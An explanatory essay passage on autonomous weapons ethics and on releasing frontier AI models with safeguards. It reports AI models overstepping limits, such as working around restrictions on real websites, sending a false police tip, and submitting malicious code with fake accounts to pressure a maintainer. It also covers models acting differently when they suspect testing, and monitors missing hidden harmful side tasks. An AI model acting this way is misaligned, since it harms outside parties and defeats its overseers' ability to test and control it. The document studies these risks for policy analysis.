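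Sharkey and Suchman also divide proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aiming point that do the least damage around a given target. The hard problem is to decide whether the target is worth any civilian lives at all. Arkin's governor addresses the easy problem, while an officer deals with the hard one before the attack by rating the target from 1 to 5. That may be sensible, but the officer may not know then who will be nearby during the attack.

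Sharkey and Suchman are most persuasive about language. Arkin's design also contains a variable called "guilt", which increases each time somebody tells the system that it has committed a violation. When its value passes a limit, the weapon stops firing. This could be a useful safety device, but as they point out, it works like a thermostat, and "weapons disabler" would describe it better. A legislator who hears that a robot can feel guilt may expect far more from it.

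### Objections that accuracy would not answer

Suppose that a robot really did kill fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same situation. Three objections would remain.

One objection to autonomous weapons is that no one may be accountable for what they do. A court can try a soldier for a war crime but cannot punish a machine, and the commander may have been unable to foresee what the machine would do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that this makes such weapons unethical, and Human Rights Watch has also warned of gaps in accountability. Arkin replies that a human must always be responsible, as with any other weapon. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) defends the weapons on different grounds. It denies that responsibility is the crucial moral question and considers instead whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly.

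Governments could reduce the accountability problem by making a named officer or the state liable for whatever the weapon does. But when nobody could have predicted the outcome, this liability would work like insurance, compensating victims without showing that anybody had done wrong. Some victims would find that inadequate.

The objection from dignity is harder to settle with evidence. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who founded a campaign group on robot arms control with Sharkey, Sparrow and the physicist Jürgen Altmann, argues that nobody may delegate a decision to kill to an automated process, and that each use of lethal force requires an informed and considered human decision. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow later based a similar objection on the respect that combatants owe even to their enemies. A lower error rate will not change the mind of someone who accepts this. But a villager who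 is more likely to survive a robot's attack than a soldier's might reasonably care more about surviving. The principle would also rule out much existing practice, since gunners who shell a grid square do not consider each person in it.

The remaining objection is that governments will go to war more readily if they can send machines instead of their own troops. The additional wars could offset the harm avoided by using more humane weapons, and better-performing weapons could make governments even more willing to fight. But remotely piloted drones already keep pilots out of danger, so a ban on autonomy alone would leave much of this incentive in place.

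The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a position between Arkin's and Asaro's. In 2011 its president, Jakob Kellenberger, accepted that a robot might be programmed to behave more cautiously than a human, but asked what would happen if nobody could make the programming reliable in battle. Since 2021 the organisation has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting the others. These rules could leave sensor-fuzed anti-tank shells legal. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

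### Patriot, Gaza and Ukraine

Arkin lists the Patriot air-defence system among existing autonomous weapons. Its record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is a useful test of his hope that machines will avoid human errors. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and on 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

In the first case, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the aircraft's identification signal was not working. The American crew had about a minute to decide and approved the launch. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that operators had been trained to trust the software. People were therefore involved in the decision, but they had neither the time nor the information to correct the software's error. Unlike the Vincennes crew, who had relied too much on their own expectations, the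 Patriot crew trusted their equipment too much.

The board also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, so the system had millions of chances to make a mistake. Even a very low error rate could cause several disasters at that scale.

The best-known system in Gaza recommended targets but did not fire on them. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they approved targets after about 20 seconds, although they knew the program was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. They also said the army permitted killing 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined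 each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, the permitted number of civilian deaths did more harm than the program's errors. An ethical governor would have allowed the same strikes if officers had entered the same limit. The program may also have encouraged more attacks by supplying targets faster than human analysts could have found them.

In Ukraine, a pilot typically picks a target through a drone's camera, and software guides the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Most of these drones fall outside the definition of autonomous weapons because a human chose the target. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armies have used drones that can strike independently in only a few instances. No reliable figures exist on how often those drones hit civilians, or how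 often soldiers would have done so in their place.

### Precision weapons and civilian deaths

Arkin compares autonomous weapons with guided bombs, which Human Rights Watch has urged armies to use in cities. He finds it inconsistent to call for these bombs while demanding a ban on robots that might be even more precise. The two positions are compatible, since a person chooses the target of a guided bomb. But guided bombs have a long combat record, which makes them the best available evidence of how greater precision affects civilian deaths.

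A guided bomb aimed at a building in a town almost certainly endangers fewer people nearby than the many unguided bombs needed to hit the same building. Comparisons between whole wars are less encouraging. Carl Conetta of the Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, compared the 1999 air war over Kosovo with the first months of bombing in Afghanistan in 2001. About a third of the weapons used in Kosovo were guided, while more than half were in Afghanistan.

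| Campaign | Bombs and missiles | Civilians killed | Deaths per 1,000 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999 | 23,000 | About 500 | 22 |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 12,000 | 1,000 to 1,300 | 83 to 108 |

The more precise campaign killed about four times as many civilians per weapon. The comparison shows that the choice of targets can outweigh a large improvement in accuracy. It does not show that guidance made bombing deadlier, because the two wars had different aims and targets, and the Afghan estimate relied on press reports and is uncertain.

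Official claims about precision can also be badly wrong. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted*, a 2017 investigation in the New York Times Magazine. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Many of these strikes hit exactly where the planners aimed, but the intelligence about who was there was wrong or out of date.

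The rules of engagement matter as well. The United States relaxed its rules in Afghanistan in 2017, while the weapons hardly changed. The political scientist Neta Crawford found that the number of civilians killed by American-led air strikes there rose by about 330 percent between 2016 and 2019.

Precise weapons probably cause fewer deaths per strike when the target and the rules stay the same. Their effect on total deaths is unknown because nobody can observe how many strikes governments would have ordered without them. Governments might never have approved some of the strikes on militants in crowded cities if their only option had been unguided bombs.

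### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also permits self-destructing mines. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

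The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened during the last night in Geneva. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still told states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the result.

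The final decision gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, and the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

The argument that robots could be more humane than soldiers does not seem to have decided the outcome. Russia contended that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Arkin similarly wrote in 2013 that existing law appeared adequate at first glance. But his moratorium would have barred the weapons until somebody had shown that they met the standard, whereas the Geneva decision lets armies deploy them while the talks continue.

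Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the bans on mines and cluster munitions did. Sharkey and Suchman recommended that route in 2013. But compliance would be much harder to check. An inspector can count the submunitions in a shell, whereas engineers can add autonomy to many weapons through software. Inspectors may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or a program chose its target.

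### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in 2012, and Arkin thought at the time that it was almost a moratorium. The 2023 revision requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many new systems before development and again before use. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

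Since then the emphasis has moved towards speed. In September 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the services because the normal purchasing process cannot keep up with the technology.

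The Army's autonomous mine-layer shows what the services currently want from autonomy. In tests in Michigan in May 2026, which the Army announced in July, soldiers first fired the truck-mounted Volcano dispenser by remote control. Sampson reports that it then laid two minefields without human assistance. The obvious benefit is that no driver has to enter a dangerous area. The published account gives no indication that the system checks for civilians before it scatters its mines. Similarly, weapons designers in the 1950s argued for clean bombs while the armed forces were buying small ones.

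In a dispute with the Pentagon, its supplier Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use the company's AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He added that such weapons needed oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist, and that the company had offered to help improve reliability. Anthropic's stated position on autonomous weapons is therefore closer to Arkin's moratorium than to Asaro's ban, because better technology and oversight could meet its objections.

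The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It argued that a company able to influence its models after delivery was a security problem. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal appeals court accepted that argument 2–1 in September. In August, a court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

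## Frontier AI models released with safeguards

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, accept that some of these models could help people make weapons or break into computers. They release them anyway, arguing that safeguards reduce the risk enough. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing or assisting serious harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering what users ask. The companies make this argument in documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that specify which abilities call for which precautions.

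### Thresholds in the companies' frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. It is Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. OpenAI may release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

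In July 2025 OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* applied the High level to a system that browses the web and runs code. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive proof that the system had crossed the threshold. It later gave the same rating to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology. The levels are broad, so a company can make a model noticeably better at biology without having to move it up a level.

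The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the release of a model that reaches one of its risk thresholds, called "critical capability levels". A safety case is a detailed analysis showing that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. A February 2026 rewrite dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and become more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, centres on recommendations for the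 whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

In all three frameworks, the company sets the threshold, judges whether its own model has crossed it and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The 1 percent dud limit for cluster bomblets was arbitrary, but outsiders could count duds and show that a bomblet had exceeded it. It is much harder for them to disprove a company's claim that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk.

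### The release of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The *System Card* (2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

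For known weapons, Anthropic assumes that the model is dangerous and relies on safeguards, chiefly filters that check conversations as they happen, so its case for release is an argument for a safer version. For new weapons, it argues that the model is not capable enough to need the highest level of protection, an argument that would hold even without safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that specialists who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that non-expert users failed to notice. Anthropic nevertheless restricts some biology research that could be used for good or harm, with the same expanded safeguards it uses for its Fable models.

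Anthropic may well be overcautious about CB-1. It wrote of a similar model, Mythos 5.1, that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model crosses that threshold. Unlike the makers of the M85 bomblet, who gave themselves the benefit of the doubt, Anthropic chose caution when it was unsure.

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on 61 harmful coding requests, such as writing malware, and ran each one ten times without the filters it uses in its products. The model refused 81.0 percent of the time, compared with 88.5 percent for Mythos 5.1 in earlier testing. With training alone, Opus 5.5 therefore failed to refuse about a fifth of the time, so the safety of the product depends heavily on the filters. According to the system card, Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a very serious way around its cyber safeguards.

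Outside organisations do some checking, but their access has often been limited. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the model before release. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the text of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

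A later release shows how much these thresholds depend on judgement. In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model for 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

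### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells its most powerful model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for both states that they share "identical model weights", the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fable is available to the public, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has some of these safeguards relaxed and is available only to vetted people and organisations.

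Fable's extra safeguards are separate from the model. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes them as a layer that Anthropic applies while the model runs. Fable without them is Mythos, whereas a bomblet with a self-destruct fuze is a different object from one without it.

Fable, the safer version, also has not replaced the more dangerous Mythos, because Anthropic offers both. That can be reasonable if the vetting works, since a hospital laboratory or a security team may need the help that Fable blocks. But then the protection against misuse of Mythos depends largely on who gets an account and whether they keep it secure.

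### How the safeguards work

Developers combine four main kinds of safeguard. Most stop working once the weights are public, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model.

| Safeguard | How it works | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | After the main training, the developer trains the model further until it tends to decline dangerous requests | Users can train the refusals away |
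| Input and output filters | Separate AI systems check requests and answers, then block them or redirect them | Whoever runs the model can leave the filters out |
| Removal of dangerous training data | The developer deletes hazardous material so that the model never learns it | Largely survives, but users can supply the missing material |
| Restricted access | The developer admits verified users and can close accounts | Does not survive |

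Filters have to be fast and use little compute, because they check every request. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage design in Claude Opus 5. A small probe monitors the model's internal activity during each request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates both the request and the answer. The probe also covers files, search results and anything else the model reads. When a cyber filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 does the same in biology, handing blocked requests to Opus 5, which Anthropic says can give a malicious user less help.

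Of the four safeguards, only removing data changes what the model learns. OpenAI filters GPT-5.5's training data with automated safety classifiers. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material about biological threats out of the data they used to train models. These models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through as many as 10,000 steps of further training, but could still use it when it was in the prompt. Filtering also conflicts with one of the main reasons for building such models, which is to assist researchers, because a model needs training in virology to help virologists.

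The companies' argument therefore works mainly for models that people use through the developer's service. It is much weaker when the developer publishes a model's weights, and it would fail in much the same way if somebody stole a closed model's weights. Even for closed models, outside testers keep finding gaps in the safeguards.

### Request volumes and miss rates

The harm formula for munitions can be adapted to a filter by replacing units used with the number of dangerous requests, and the failure rate with the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers anyway. As an invented example, suppose a model receives a billion requests a day and 100 of them are serious attempts to get help with a weapon.

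| Scenario | Dangerous requests a year | Miss rate | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 36,500 | 100% | 36,500 |
| Safeguards | 36,500 | 1% | 365 |
| Safeguards, ten times the use | 365,000 | 1% | 3,650 |
| Better safeguards, ten times the use | 365,000 | 0.1% | 365 |
| Safeguards, with a bypass that works half the time for one week | 36,500 | 1%, then 50% for a week | 708 |

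The last row has no close parallel among bomblets, because each dud fails independently, while someone who finds a way past a filter can share it with thousands of others the same day. In this example, about as much damage occurs in one bad week as in the rest of the year. If the company took 30 days to fix the problem, the total would be about 1,800.

A person can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer. In practice, the attempts are not independent, and a company that watches for repeated attempts can close the account long before the hundredth.

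Filters annoy so many users because harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones. With the same numbers, a filter that wrongly blocked only one harmless request in a thousand would block about a million a day to catch 99 dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted this trade-off when it launched Fable 5 and blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026 it relaxed the filters and cut the number of blocked questions by about 85 percent, according to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'*.

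The formula is least useful for the worst outcomes. Most of the 365 answered requests would lead to nothing, because the person would give up, fail in the laboratory or never have meant any harm. But a single request could in principle lead to an epidemic, so an average over several years without an epidemic would be a poor estimate of the risk.

### Evidence from outside the companies' tests

Casualty records exist for mines, but nobody keeps a comparable register of people harmed with the help of AI models. Three kinds of evidence from 2026 come closest.

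#### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

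This study supports the claim that models of that period were safe enough to release, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards made a difference, because it did not compare models with and without them. It is also not strong evidence that the models gave no help, because the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the pooled estimate of the effect ranged from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling. The models are now more than a year old, and Anthropic treats much newer ones as able to help people who have basic training.

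Experts may also be a greater concern than novices. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This supports the claim that companies can detect misuse, but it also means that the scientists could use the models in those ways until Anthropic stopped them.

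#### Actions on real websites

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the case. The company called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

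More serious incidents occurred during cybersecurity tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that this caused no real-world harm.

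Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

The cybersecurity incidents count against the claim that training alone keeps a model within its limits. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The incidents do not show that the filters on released models fail, because AISI and Anthropic's testing partner had run the models without their cyber safeguards. They do show that some of the danger comes before release, when filters are off so that testers can measure what the model can do. Fallout from the tests of clean hydrogen bombs was a similar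 but vastly larger harm.

#### Software flaws

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and finds that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

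The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed stable, but the total number of flaws has grown much larger. At 1.4 percent, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. However, AI did not create most of these flaws, and defenders can fix a flaw once somebody has reported it. The figures do not show whether safeguards worked, because they do not include which models people used or whether any filter restricted them. They do suggest that the increase in discoveries has not made the average flaw more likely to be attacked.

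### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a bomblet, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Test scenarios often contain signs that they are tests, such as implausible company names or an unusually convenient opportunity to break the rules. A model that detects these signs may follow the rules during the test and break them elsewhere, in which case the measured failure rate will be too low.

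This problem is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model reliably does what its developers and users intend, in 96 percent of cases. The model may not have believed this or behaved differently because of it. But in the worst case, only the other 4 percent of runs would be good evidence about ordinary use. If testers ran 1,000 trials and saw no misbehaviour, the 40 informative ones would rule out only failure rates above about 7.5 percent, by the same statistical rule as for the mine tests.

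Anthropic tried to measure when awareness of being tested affects behaviour by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity. It found signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. The complaint is fair because nobody can correct the test results without this estimate.

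A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the scenario in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often treated its targets as simulated people, for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so they advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

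Newer models did better in these follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' greater awareness of being tested. Either would produce the same scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

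### Monitoring, patching and withdrawal

Developers of AI models can improve or withdraw them after release as long as they keep the weights, whereas the maker of a cluster bomb cannot improve the fuze or recall the bomblets once the bomb has been dropped. Developers can also withdraw a model faster than an army could remove its mines from a battlefield. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that both models came out on 9 June 2026 and that Anthropic suspended access to them three days later, after a US export-control directive. Fable was back in use by August.

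Software also leaves better records than munitions do. Deminers in Kuwait and south Lebanon had no complete log of every shell. After the first cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic was able to search about 141,000 transcripts, and it found three cases. It had overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January, so it widened the search to 481 million. The wider search found nothing else as serious, although the records had gone unread for months.

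But monitoring may become less effective. Automated monitors usually read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In Anthropic's tests of whether a model could carry out a harmful side task unnoticed, monitors that could read this reasoning almost always caught Opus 5.5. On one test with the reasoning hidden, the model succeeded 49 percent of the time. In a December analysis, AISI warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

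Developers can update a model after release, so a safety test can also go out of date. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tests models with 542 biology prompts that range from harmless to catastrophic. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most scores stayed flat over a month, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent. Users probably welcomed that change, but a later one could let through more of the dangerous requests, and a system card describes only the safeguards at launch.

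None of these advantages applies to a model whose weights are public. Its developer can publish a safer version, but cannot delete copies people have already downloaded.

### The case for release and the critics' reply

The benefits of releasing these models are much less speculative than those of a clean hydrogen bomb. Defenders use them to find and fix software flaws before attackers find them. Doctors and patients use them to interpret laboratory results, and biologists use them in research. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, trained a biology model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. A ban or a long delay would give up some of these benefits and leave some patients worse off.

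Developers also argue that releasing a safeguarded model does little extra harm, because determined users could get similar help from a rival's model, perhaps one with weaker safeguards or public weights. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Critics can reply that the companies are all one another's rivals. If each one lowers its standards to match the least careful, the frameworks will fail when they matter most. Comparing a model with a rival's also makes sense only if nobody can restrain the rival, and a ban would try to restrain it.

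Restricted access weakens the defensive argument for general release. Anthropic can give Mythos to vetted security teams and biologists without offering the same abilities to everyone, which is roughly what it does. This provides much of the defensive benefit at lower risk, but it does less for small organisations that cannot pass the vetting and whose software also needs fixing.

Critics also have some support from organisations that work closely with the companies. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says that progress in capabilities has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. Anthropic has called for "pacing the frontier", and Opus 5.5 was its first release after that call. Some politicians and campaigners go further and want to ban superintelligence.

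## Aligned superintelligence as an alternative to a ban

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far outperforms people at almost all intellectual work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes a strict definition from campaigners for a ban, which requires the system to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". No company has announced such a system, though several are trying to build one.

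An aligned superintelligence would reliably do what its developers or users intend, even when they could no longer follow its work. Most people who want to build one accept that a misaligned superintelligence could be catastrophic. As with the clean hydrogen bomb, the safer version does not exist yet, and its supporters say they must keep developing the dangerous technology to get it.

### The companies' reasons

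Anthropic assumes that somebody will build powerful AI. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that the world is better off with "safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than if only less careful developers were there. Its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* adds a technical reason, which is that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers without such systems might be unable to study them. Some safety methods, such as having one model criticise another, also work only with fairly capable models.

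The essay allows for stopping if alignment turns out to be essentially impossible. Anthropic would then gather the evidence and raise the alarm so that governments could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. But the essay concedes that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. In that case, the evidence would come too late to help.

OpenAI puts more weight on combining safety and capability work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models, and that safety had to improve faster relative to capability. In November 2025 OpenAI added that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them". That condition applies only to deployment, so a company could build such a system before knowing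 whether it could control it.

Safe Superintelligence Inc., which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and two partners founded in June 2024, promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It planned to make safe superintelligence its only product, which would protect it from commercial pressure. The promise is hard to check because safety and capability can't be measured on a common scale. In November 2025 Sutskever softened the plan, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had come to see more value in releasing powerful AI gradually, so that people could see what it does.

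### A system that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, wants developers to build a different kind of AI system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, traces the worst dangers to agency, meaning that a system pursues goals by acting in the world. It proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI", which has two parts, neither of which is meant to have goals. One generates theories to explain the available data and estimates the probability of each. The other uses those theories to answer questions and attaches a probability to each answer.

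Scientists could use such a system for research, including research into whether anyone can build a safe agent. It could also estimate the chance that an action proposed by an agent that other people built would cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots similarly checks a proposed action before the robot carries it out. In June 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

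One objection is that customers want agents. Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems able to act will outcompete systems that only advise, partly because they can choose what to learn next. Another objection is that almost anybody could turn a good enough question-answerer into an agent. A short program could query it for the action that would best achieve some goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. The design therefore needs rules about who may use it and how, much as a clean bomb needed a promise that nobody would make it dirty again.

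### Replacement or addition

Scientist AI would replace the risky technology if developers built it instead of superintelligent agents, but would supplement those agents if developers used it as a guardrail. The plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence would all, at first, add a safer technology without replacing the risky one, because building an aligned system does not by itself stop a company's rivals from building a misaligned one.

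A simple model shows when adding a safer developer would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of building a misaligned superintelligence, and that one such system is enough to cause a disaster. A sixth developer then joins, with a risk of only 2 percent.

| Scenario | Risk per rival | Chance of at least one misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
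| Five rivals alone | 20% | 67% |
| The careful developer joins and rivals do not change | 20% | 68% |
| The careful developer joins and rivals copy its methods | 10% | 42% |
| The careful developer joins and rivals hurry | 25% | 77% |

In this model, the careful developer's own safety hardly matters, and the outcome depends almost entirely on how it affects other developers. The model is crude, because real developers use similar methods, so their failures would probably coincide, and because an aligned superintelligence might defend people against a misaligned one. It might even prevent anyone else from building one, which would make it a true replacement. But whoever controlled it would have power over every other developer and probably every government, and many people would see that as a reason for a ban.

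There is evidence that a safety-focused company at the frontier can influence its competitors. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued similar frameworks within a year. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes a leaked draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic has long argued that leading in AI earns it a voice in Washington, and Hashim thinks it used that voice to propose rules that would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after safety advocates protested, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. One bad draft does not refute the strategy, but it shows how a company at the frontier can acquire interests that conflict with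 its reasons for being there.

### What would lift a ban

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. As worded in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time CAIS published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bengio also signed, which is consistent with his proposal for a different kind of system. In the organisers' own polling, 64 percent of respondents agreed with the Statement and 5 percent supported the status quo.

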